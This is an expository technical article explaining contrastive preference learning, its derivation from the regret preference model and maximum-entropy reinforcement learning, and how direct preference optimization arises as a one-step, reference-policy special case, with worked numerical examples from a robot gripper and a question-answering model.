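# Contrastive preference learning and its relation to direct preference optimization

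## Learning a policy from pairwise comparisons

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains an artificial agent from judgements of the form "this attempt was better than that one". Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) for tasks that take many steps, such as controlling a robot arm. It is closely related to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published five months earlier in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn co-authored both papers. Both methods adjust a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take, so that the behaviour people preferred becomes more probable relative to the behaviour they rejected.

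For example, a robot gripper on a rail might start two steps from a drawer handle. In attempt A, it moves forward twice and reaches the handle. In attempt B, it moves forward, then back, and ends where it began. A person watches both and picks A.

Suppose that at every position the gripper moves forward with probability 0.4, moves back with probability 0.4 and stays put with probability 0.2. Attempts A and B then each have probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If training changes the three numbers to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A has probability 0.36 and B has 0.12, which makes A three times as probable as B. CPL and DPO train the policy to increase this ratio, but different probabilities can give the same ratio. If training instead changes only the second move, to 0.3 for forward, 0.1 for back and 0.6 for staying put, A is again three times as probable as B, but its own probability falls from 0.16 to 0.12.

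### States, actions and values

The gripper's position is the state and each move is an action. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s. A segment is a stretch of behaviour recorded as states and actions in order, so attempt A is the segment "two steps away, forward, one step away, forward". The policy's contribution to the probability of a segment is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the segment's actions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is why sums of log-probabilities are common in this subject.

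A reward is a number attached to taking an action in a state. In this example, the move that reaches the handle earns 1, every other move earns 0, and the attempt ends at the handle. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps later counts for 0.81. A segment's partial return is the discounted sum of its rewards, which is 0.9 for A and 0 for B. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a rule for which state follows which action. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible in an MDP.

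The value of a state is the discounted reward that a policy collects, on average, from that state onwards. The best policy for the gripper always moves forward, so under it the value is 1 at one step from the handle and 0.9 at two steps. An action value is the average discounted reward if the agent takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. Moving back from one step away earns nothing and leaves the gripper two steps away, where the value is 0.9. Discounting that value by 0.9 for the step taken gives an action value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

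The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. At one step from the handle, moving back has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, staying put has −0.1, and moving forward has 0. These are optimal advantages because they are computed under the best policy, and they measure how much value each action loses compared with the best action. CPL starts from optimal advantages, whereas older methods start from rewards.

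### The one-step case

Work on language models usually simplifies this setting to a contextual bandit, an MDP that stops after one step. The agent sees a context, takes one action, and receives one reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of human ratings. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer. Here the question is the context, or state, the whole answer is the action, and the language model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible answer.

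With a single step there is nothing to discount, so the action value is the reward. If the gripper started one step away and its attempt ended after one move, moving forward would be worth 1 and each other move would be worth 0. The state would be worth 0.4 under the untrained policy, so moving forward would have an advantage of 0.6.

A language model's answer can be described as a single action or as a series of actions, one for each token (a word or part of a word). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) treated each token as an action, but gave a reward only for the finished summary and did not discount. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, called their setting a bandit, in which the model responds to a customer's prompt,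 receives a reward and the episode ends. Hejna and colleagues object that this one-step description leaves out the several turns over which people talk to language models. The objection is fair for conversations but matters much less for a single summary.

### Turning choices into scores

In practice nobody writes down the reward for a good answer or a graceful movement. The data consist of choices, and some assumption has to connect the choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a score S and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

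P(A beats B) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B)))

The logistic function, often written σ, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one option is preferred to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can reveal differences in score but not the overall level.

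Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this model to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A clip's score was the undiscounted sum of its rewards. For the gripper, this makes the gap between A and B equal to 1, so the model gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. With a discount of 0.9, the gap is 0.9 and the chance is 71%.

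Real raters are noisy in ways the formula does not fully capture. The bare model predicts near certainty for large gaps, but people go on making mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate does not correspond to a gap of 1, for which the model predicts that each rater picks A with probability 0.73, because two people who choose independently with that probability agree only about 61% of the time.

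The choice of score is a separate assumption about how people judge segments. If the score is the sum of the rewards in a segment, the assumption is that raters care about how much reward they see. Hejna and colleagues reject this assumption and derive CPL from a different score.

### Imitation and its limits

A simpler way to use examples of good behaviour is to copy them. Given a recording of attempt A, training raises log π(forward | two steps away) and log π(forward | one step away). Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. For language models it is called supervised fine-tuning, and the examples are usually answers that people wrote.

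Imitation learning needs good examples to copy, and people cannot always provide them. Christiano and colleagues give the case of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, where a person can recognise a good backflip but cannot demonstrate one. In language, Stiennon and colleagues object that imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym. Imitation also inherits the flaws of its examples. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used two large automatic quality estimators to compare human reference translations with those of a 13-billion-parameter model. For translation into English, one estimator rated the model's version higher 73% of the time and the other 60%. For translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. Automatic ratings are weaker evidence than human ratings would be, but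 these suggest that training a model only to reproduce the references would sometimes teach it to translate worse.

Comparisons avoid some of this, since a person can say which of two answers is better without being able to write either. They also carry information about what to avoid, which a collection of good examples lacks. Preference training still nearly always starts from a policy learned by imitation. In their robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate all the recorded segments, both preferred and dispreferred, and found that this helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

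### The two-stage route

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its standard form, takes the fine-tuned policy and improves it in two stages.

The first stage fits a reward model to the comparisons. For language models this is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, dispreferred response))

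averaged over the pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it puts the dispreferred response ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. This is ordinary supervised learning, a logistic regression on score differences.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The quantity to maximise is

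average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy in training. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one concentrates on responses that the old one found unlikely. The number β sets the price of departing.

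The one-move version of the gripper task illustrates the effect. The reference policy moves forward with probability 0.4, so its average reward is 0.4 and its penalty is zero. Changing the action probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 raises the average reward to 0.6, with a divergence of 0.10 from the reference policy. Changing them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 raises the average reward to 0.9, with a divergence of 0.56. With β = 1, the average reward minus the penalty is 0.40 for the reference policy, 0.50 for the moderate change and 0.34 for the drastic one, so the moderate change scores highest even though the drastic one has the highest average reward.

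The penalty limits how far a policy can go in pursuit of reward, mainly because the reward is an estimate. A reward model has seen a limited range of responses, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies against the same reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but labellers liked them less as optimisation increased. With the most optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

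Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models had got worse at some standard language tasks. Raising β did not fully repair the damage, and it lowered the reward. Mixing in some of the original pretraining objective worked better. Christiano and colleagues protected their reward model differently, by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed so that the reward model kept learning about the policy's new behavior.

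The two stages need different resources, and fitting the reward model takes little computation but a lot of human time. The robot and Atari experiments of 2017 each needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, at three to five seconds per comparison. For summarisation, labellers spent thousands of hours on a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

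Reinforcement learning needs no new labels once the reward model exists, but it needs a lot of generated text. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days on this stage for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. For the largest InstructGPT model, training with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining the underlying GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so compute alone is a rather weak argument against the reinforcement learning stage.

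A better argument is that reinforcement learning is complicated to run. PPO for a language model involves the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and usually another network that estimates values, and engineers have to tune them all together. Rafailov and colleagues call the procedure complex and often unstable. Hejna and colleagues add that long tasks make credit assignment difficult. When a long attempt succeeds, the algorithm has to estimate which moves led to the reward, and those estimates are noisy. They argue that this is why earlier work was mostly limited to one-step problems or to robots whose state is described by a short list of numbers rather than camera images.

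### Leaving out the reward model

CPL and DPO both train a policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They express the Bradley–Terry score in terms of the policy's log-probabilities, so the policy can be fitted directly to the comparisons by supervised learning. Both still rely on an assumption about how people choose, and if that assumption is wrong, there is no separate reward model to inspect.

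Neither method has made reinforcement learning obsolete. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) describes DPO and similar methods as far simpler than reinforcement learning, but says that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out". Lambert acknowledges that the reasons are hard to identify.

CPL is easy to confuse with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues proposed for translation. CPO modifies DPO by dropping the reference policy, which saves memory and time, and adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred translation. It compares whole translations of the same sentence, so it covers only the one-step case, and it does not use the optimal advantages that CPL starts from. Its preference labels were also mostly automatic, with quality estimators picking the better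 and worse translation for about 20,000 sentence pairs and people labelling about 1,000 more.

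## How contrastive preference learning is derived

The sum of rewards is a poor score for a segment when rewards are rare. Suppose the gripper starts three steps from the handle and a rater compares two clips of two moves each. In the first clip, the gripper moves forward twice and ends one step from the handle. In the second, it moves back twice and ends five steps away. Neither clip contains a reward, so both have a partial return of 0, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. But nearly everyone would pick the first clip. Hejna and colleagues start their derivation of CPL from this problem.

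Partial return can also favour the wrong clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip the car heads for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash, so the car loses no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, even though the car is about to crash.

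### Scoring segments by regret

Knox and colleagues proposed scoring segments by regret. The regret of one action is its optimal advantage A*(s, a) with the sign reversed, or V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V* and Q* are the state value and the action value under the optimal policy. In the version that Hejna and colleagues use, a segment's score is the discounted sum of its optimal advantages:

S = Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t)

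Here t counts the segment's moves, starting from 0. The regret preference model puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ(S₁ − S₂)

If the advantages in one segment sum to −1 and those in the other sum to −4, the gap is 3, and under the model there is a 95% chance that the rater picks the first segment.

In the gripper example, moving forward is always optimal, so the approaching clip scores 0. Moving back has an advantage of −0.154 from three steps away and −0.139 from four steps away, which gives the retreating clip a discounted score of −0.28. The model therefore predicts that 57% of raters pick the approaching clip. This percentage is low because completing the task earns a reward of only 1. Larger rewards would make the predicted choices more consistent. If reaching the handle earned 10, the gap between the scores would be 2.8 and the prediction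 would be 94%.

When every action has only one possible outcome, the values of the states in the middle of a segment cancel out of its regret. This leaves the value of the starting state, minus the rewards collected and the discounted value of the final state. Partial return includes only the rewards, not the values of the starting and final states. As Knox and colleagues point out, the two models predict the same preferences if outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the starting values are then equal and the final values are zero.

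When outcomes depend on chance, Q* averages over them, so luck does not affect the score. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision under this model even in a clip where the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the rating interface can influence which one they judge. The model also assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible in fields where they have little expertise. Regret predicted human choices better than partial return did in Knox and colleagues' data, but the derivation of CPL assumes the regret model.

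### From advantages to log-probabilities

CPL connects regret to the policy through maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. The policy maximises the average of

Σ γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) − α log π(a_t | s_t) ]

The term −log π is large for improbable actions, so it works as a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. Its average is the entropy of the policy. The number α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues take the key result from Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, a thesis on predicting human behaviour. Under this objective, the optimal advantage of an action is α times the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy:

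A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The reason is easiest to see in a single state. The agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise the average of Q(a) − α log π(a). Define

V = α log Σ_a exp(Q(a)/α)

p(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α)

This choice of V makes the numbers p(a) sum to 1, so p is itself a policy. Since Q(a) = V + α log p(a), the quantity to maximise becomes

V − α × KL(π ‖ p)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is p and the maximum value is V. Taking the logarithm of p(a) gives the identity Q(a) − V = α log p(a).

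In the one-move version of the gripper task, moving forward has value 1 and each of the other two moves has value 0. With α = 1, V is log(e + 1 + 1) = 1.551. The best policy moves forward with probability 0.576 and chooses each of the other moves with probability 0.212. The advantages are 1 − 1.551 = −0.551 and 0 − 1.551 = −1.551, which are the logarithms of those probabilities. With α = 0.1, the bonus for randomness is so small that the best policy moves forward more than 99.9% of the time.

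Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove the result for tasks with many steps. Action values now include the discounted value of the next state, which includes future bonuses. They take any policy, compute its action values, and use the formula for p to build a new policy from those values. Applying the KL argument step by step shows that no action value is lower under the new policy. An optimal policy cannot be improved, so it must already have this form.

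"Optimal" therefore means optimal for reward and randomness together, and the two can conflict. In the full gripper task, an attempt ends when the gripper reaches the handle, and the policy then stops earning bonuses for randomness. With α = 1, choosing among three moves at random earns a bonus of about 1.1 per move, more than the single reward of 1 for reaching the handle, so the best policy under this objective mostly stays away from the handle. The identity is useful for finding good behaviour only if α is small compared with the rewards.

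The bonus also changes the regret model. In Knox and colleagues' version, an optimal action has zero regret, but under the identity an action has zero advantage only if its probability is 1. Suppose two clips each show an optimal action, one in a state with ten equally good options and the other in a state where one option is far better than the rest. Ordinary regret is zero in both, so the model predicts that raters split evenly between them. With the entropy bonus, each of the ten options has probability 0.1 and an advantage of −2.3α. The model then predicts that 91% of raters pick the clip with only one good option if α = 1, and 56% if α = 0.1. It is hard to see why real raters would have this preference, which is another reason to want a small α.

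### The loss

One could use the regret model by training a network to output advantages directly, much as the two-stage route trains a reward model, and then turning the advantages into a policy. The difficulty is that probabilities sum to 1, so by the identity the advantages must satisfy

Σ_a exp(A(s, a)/α) = 1

in every state. Nothing makes an ordinary network obey this. If it outputs 2, 1 and 1 for the gripper's three moves and α = 1, the exponentials sum to 12.8. With three actions the repair is easy: subtract log 12.8 from each output. A robot arm that can move by any amount in any direction has infinitely many actions in each state, so the sum becomes an integral. Hejna and colleagues consider it intractable to enforce the condition there with a large network.

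A policy satisfies the condition automatically. A language model converts its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, and a robot policy can output the centre and width of a bell curve, which always has an area of 1. CPL therefore never learns an advantage function. It trains a policy π_θ, where θ is the network's adjustable numbers, and replaces each advantage in the regret model with α log π_θ(a | s). Rafailov proposed linking advantages and likelihoods, according to the CPL paper's statement of contributions.

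The resulting loss is

L(θ) = −average of log σ(S⁺ − S⁻)

S⁺ = α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺ | s_t⁺)

S⁻ = α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻ | s_t⁻)

The plus sign marks the states and actions of the preferred segment, and the minus sign marks those of the dispreferred segment. S⁺ and S⁻ are the segments' scores, and their difference is the margin. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in the two-stage route, but it uses scores from the policy instead of rewards.

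In the two attempts from the beginning, A moves forward twice, B moves forward and then back, and the rater picks A. The untrained policy gives forward and back the same probability, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The first move is the same in both attempts, so it cancels and only the second move affects the margin. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 for forward and 0.2 for each other move, the margin becomes 0.9 × (log 0.6 − log 0.2) = 0.99, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The predicted chance that the rater picks A is then 73%, and the loss falls to 0.32.

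The temperature α determines how much more probable the policy must make one attempt than the other to explain a given rate of choice. Suppose 75% of raters prefer attempt A to attempt B and there is no discounting. With α = 1, the policy that fits this rate makes A three times as probable as B. With α = 0.1, it makes A about 59,000 times as probable. Choosing a small α therefore means assuming that even modest agreement among raters reflects a large difference in how often a good agent would make each attempt.

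The loss is computed only from recorded behaviour and the probabilities the policy assigns to it. Training therefore doesn't require the policy to act or a model of which state follows which action. Hejna and colleagues consider this a main benefit, because an old dataset of mediocre attempts can be used for training. The source of the data may still affect what the policy learns.

Working with a policy also removes an ambiguity that affects reward models. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the partial-return model's predictions when the segments are equally long, but it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is +1 instead, the best policy avoids the goal forever, but the model predicts the same preferences between equally long segments. CPL avoids this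 ambiguity because adding a constant to the log-probabilities in a state would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

Earlier in 2023, this ambiguity had caused trouble for a method that also does without a reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, noticed that for a fixed policy the action values determine the rewards. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows:

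r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average V(next state)

They put this expression into the partial-return model and trained the action values directly on comparisons. They had to penalize the size of the implied rewards to stop them from drifting upwards. Without this penalty, the score on one of their simulated hopping tasks fell from 74 to 10. Their method still alternates between fitting comparisons and updating values, as reinforcement learning does, and then extracts a policy, whereas CPL learns only a policy.

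### Consistency

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL, trained with this loss, always learns a consistent advantage function, meaning one that is the optimal advantage function for some reward function.

The proof constructs the reward. Take any policy π that CPL might produce and let the reward for each action be α log π(a | s). If an agent follows some other policy π′, its average reward in each state, including the entropy bonus, is

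−α × KL(π′ ‖ π)

This is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π′ = π. The original policy π is therefore optimal for the constructed reward. Every state has value zero under π, so the advantage of each action equals its reward, α log π(a | s), which is the advantage CPL uses.

The result shows that CPL avoids the problem with the unconstrained network, whose outputs may not be the optimal advantages of any reward. But it does not show that the policy is good. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so it applies equally to an untrained policy and to one trained on reversed labels. The untrained gripper, for instance, is optimal for a reward of −0.92 for moving forward or back and −1.61 for staying put. Consistency also does not imply Hejna and colleagues' claim that more preference data "only improves the implicit estimate" of the rater's reward. A batch of careless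 labels could make the estimate worse.

The same construction weakens one argument against the two-stage method. Suppose raters judge by regret, but an engineer wrongly assumes they judge by partial return and fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model then approximates the optimal advantages. Hejna and colleagues prove that using the optimal advantages as rewards leads to the same maximum-entropy policy as using the original rewards. With an error-free fit, the two-stage method therefore reaches the right policy despite the mistaken assumption, although its reinforcement learning step is unnecessary.

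### Convergence

With unlimited comparisons, CPL recovers the optimal policy for the rater's own reward function. The loss is then lowest when the policy predicts, for every pair of segments, exactly how often the rater picks each one. Because σ gives a different probability for each difference in score, the policy can match these frequencies only if it reproduces the true difference in score for every pair.

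Matching the gaps also means matching the probabilities. If two segments are identical until the last move, everything before that move cancels, so the gap between their scores determines the difference in advantage between two actions in the same state. If all such differences are right, the learned advantages in that state can be wrong only by a shared constant c. This constant would multiply the sum of exp(A/α) by exp(c/α), but the sum has to be 1 for both the true and the learned advantages, so c must be zero. Repeating the argument for the second-to-last move, and so on backwards, covers every state that appears in a segment.

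The published proof instead sets α to 1 and sums exponentiated scores over all possible last actions, relying on the exponentiated advantages summing to 1. With discounting, a power of γ multiplies the last advantage and the sum is no longer 1, so this step is exact only when γ = 1. The theorem still holds for other discounts, as can be shown by comparing segments that differ only in their last action.

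CPL makes the strong assumption that the labels follow the regret model, including the exact amount of noise that the logistic function implies. The noise is useful because the rate at which raters disagree shows how large the difference in advantage between two segments is. If raters always picked the better segment, CPL would keep increasing the margin without limit and could not recover the probabilities of the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues prove the weaker result that, under the regret model, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same set of optimal policies as the true one, whether or not the labels contain noise.

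CPL also requires knowing the discount factor, γ, that raters apply to the future, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be difficult to communicate in practice. Their main robot experiments use segments of 64 moves. The last move has about 0.1% of the weight of the first with γ = 0.9 and 53% with γ = 0.99, so a wrong guess can change which parts of a segment the policy learns from. Knox and colleagues' result does not require a known discount factor, so the comparisons contain some information about it. Hejna and colleagues suggest learning γ from the data, but γ is fixed in the CPL loss.

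The comparisons must cover all possible segments, and each pair must appear often enough to estimate how often one segment is preferred to the other. A gripper with three moves has more than 10³⁰ possible sequences of 64 moves. A real dataset contains a tiny fraction of these, so many different policies can achieve the same loss.

Finally, the policy has to be flexible enough to represent the optimal one. This brings back some of the difficulty that CPL avoided by not learning advantages. A bell curve is easy to normalise but has only one peak. If a robot arm can go around an obstacle on the left or on the right, a bell curve centred between the two routes gives the highest probability to actions that hit the obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues developed their own method because bell-curve policies can represent only a limited range of behaviour. They used a more general form, but needed a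 second network to draw actions from it. Language models have a finite vocabulary at each step, so they do not face the same trade-off.

### Contrasts and rankings

The "contrastive" in CPL's name refers to a family of methods that learn by comparing a positive example with negative ones. In image recognition, for example, a network learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of one photograph and different descriptions to other photographs. The loss is the negative logarithm of

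exp(score of the positive) / (exp(score of the positive) + sum of exp(scores of the negatives))

Hejna and colleagues identify the CPL loss as a case of noise-contrastive estimation, a technique Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 that fits a statistical model by training it to distinguish real data from artificial noise. In CPL, the preferred segment is the positive example, the dispreferred segment is the negative example, and the score is the discounted sum of log-probabilities. Unlike artificial noise, the dispreferred segment is real behaviour that may be nearly as good as the preferred one.

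An, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already applied a contrastive loss to policies in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their method, which is distinct from DPO despite the similar name, uses the average distance between the policy's actions and those recorded in a segment. They train the policy to be closer to the preferred segment than to the dispreferred one. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.9, the difference of 0.7 gives a predicted preference of 67%. Distances of 5.2 and 5.9 give the same result, even though the policy is far from both segments. To discourage this, An and colleagues multiply the distance to the dispreferred segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. Hejna and colleagues later adapted this correction for CPL.

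CPL's score is closely related to the distance used by An and colleagues. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, the log-probability of an action falls in proportion to its squared distance from the centre of the curve, so CPL also rewards the policy for being closer to the preferred segment. But CPL derives its measure from a model of how people judge. An and colleagues chose theirs for simplicity, so they have no counterpart to the convergence theorem.

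The contrastive form extends naturally to raters who put several segments in order. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best segment from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With K segments numbered from best to worst, the CPL loss for one ranking is

−Σ_k log [ exp(S_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(S_j) ]

where k runs from 1 to K and S_k is the score of the segment in place k. Each term compares one segment with all those ranked below it. This is the form of InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, except that InfoNCE has a single positive example and so a single term. With only two segments, the ranking loss reduces to the ordinary CPL loss.

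Suppose a rater ranks attempt A first, then an attempt that moves forward and stays put, then attempt B. With α = 1 and no discounting, exp(S) is the policy's probability of taking a segment's actions. If the policy moves forward with probability 0.6 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.2, the three attempts have probabilities 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12. The chance of picking A from all three is 0.36/0.60 = 60%, and the chance of then picking the second attempt over B is 50%, so the whole ranking has a probability of 30%. If training raises the probability of staying put to 0.3 and lowers that of moving back to 0.1, the chance of picking A first is still 60%, but the chance of then picking the second attempt rises to 75% and the probability of the ranking to 45%. A comparison between A and B alone would have provided no information about staying put.

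## Why direct preference optimization is a special case

DPO starts from rewards and a KL penalty, whereas CPL starts from optimal advantages and a bonus for randomness. Hejna and colleagues describe DPO as the special case of CPL in which every segment contains one action and the two segments being compared start in the same state. This is true only of a variant of CPL that includes a reference policy, because the ordinary CPL loss has none and shortening the segments does not introduce one.

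### The DPO loss

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective of the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. For each prompt x, the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward. The normaliser Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does better, for the same reason as in the derivation of CPL. Writing the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into

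β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

which is highest when π equals π*.

In the one-move gripper task, with the same reference probabilities as before (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) and β = 1, Z is 0.4e + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.687. The best policy moves forward with probability 0.644, moves back with probability 0.237 and stays put with probability 0.119. Its average reward minus the penalty is log 1.687 = 0.523, slightly higher than the earlier 0.50 for the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

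Earlier work had already found this formula, but Z(x) makes it hard to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum exactly, and Rafailov and colleagues consider even an estimate expensive. Their way around this is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

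L(θ) = −average of log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the dispreferred one. Under the gripper's best policy, the log-ratio is 0.477 for moving forward and −0.523 for moving back. Neither log-ratio equals the reward for its move, but they differ by 1, as the rewards do.

Rafailov and colleagues call β log (π_θ / π_ref) the implicit reward. They prove that writing rewards in this form does not restrict which preferences the method can represent, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one implicit reward. For the gripper, the rewards 1, 0 and 0 belong to the same family as 0.477, −0.523 and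 −0.523.

### One step from a shared state

The reduction in the appendix of the CPL paper begins with the definition of the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average V*(next state) − V*(s)

If the task ends after one step, there is no next state, so the advantage is r(s, a) − V*(s). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the state s, and V*(s) cancels from the difference between their scores. The regret model then predicts the same choices as the reward-based model that DPO uses.

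The same constant cancels here and in DPO. Under the KL penalty, the value of a prompt is the most that any policy can achieve from it, which is β log Z(x). In the gripper example, the value and β log Z(x) are both 0.523.

So far the argument concerns how raters choose. To obtain a loss, CPL also has to express advantages through the policy, and the ordinary method does this with A* = α log π*. For one step, the loss for a single pair is

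−log σ( α log π_θ(a⁺ | s) − α log π_θ(a⁻ | s) )

The plain one-step CPL loss equals the DPO loss only if the reference policy gives both actions the same probability, so that its two log-probabilities cancel. A uniform reference policy does this for every pair, so plain one-step CPL is DPO with a uniform reference policy. The KL divergence from a uniform policy over N actions is log N minus the entropy, so penalising that divergence has the same effect as rewarding entropy.

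To recover DPO with any other reference policy, the regulariser has to change. Hejna and colleagues consider raters whose preferences stay close to a reference policy μ, perhaps because they have seen only a fixed set of behaviours and do not extrapolate far beyond them. The bonus −α log π then becomes −α log (π/μ). This is the same as adding α log μ(a | s) to the reward in the maximum-entropy problem, and the link between advantage and policy becomes

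A*(s, a) = α log [π*(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

KL-constrained CPL uses this expression in the score of a segment:

S = α Σ γ^t log [π_θ(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)]

When segments have one step, α = β, and μ = π_ref, the loss is the DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues call the variant "essentially a multi-step generalization of DPO". In their robot experiments, they learned μ by imitation and scaled down the dispreferred segment's score by a factor λ, following An and colleagues. With λ below 1, the loss differs from the DPO loss even for one-step segments.

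### What the reference policy changes

Suppose a language model, asked who the South African president is, answers "Ramaphosa" with probability 0.2 and "Zuma" with probability 0.4, and 75% of raters prefer "Ramaphosa". With a temperature of 1, both methods fit a margin of log 3 ≈ 1.10, since σ(1.10) ≈ 0.75. The trained probabilities of the two answers are π_R and π_Z. For plain CPL the margin is log (π_R / π_Z), so it makes "Ramaphosa" 3 times as probable as "Zuma". For DPO the margin is log (π_R / π_Z) − log (0.2 / 0.4), so it makes "Ramaphosa" 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as probable. If all other answers keep their combined probability of 0.4, CPL gives "Ramaphosa" 0.45 and "Zuma" 0.15, while DPO gives them 0.36 and 0.24.

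Both methods infer the same difference in reward from the same raters. They produce different policies because CPL balances reward against randomness, whereas DPO balances it against staying close to the reference policy.

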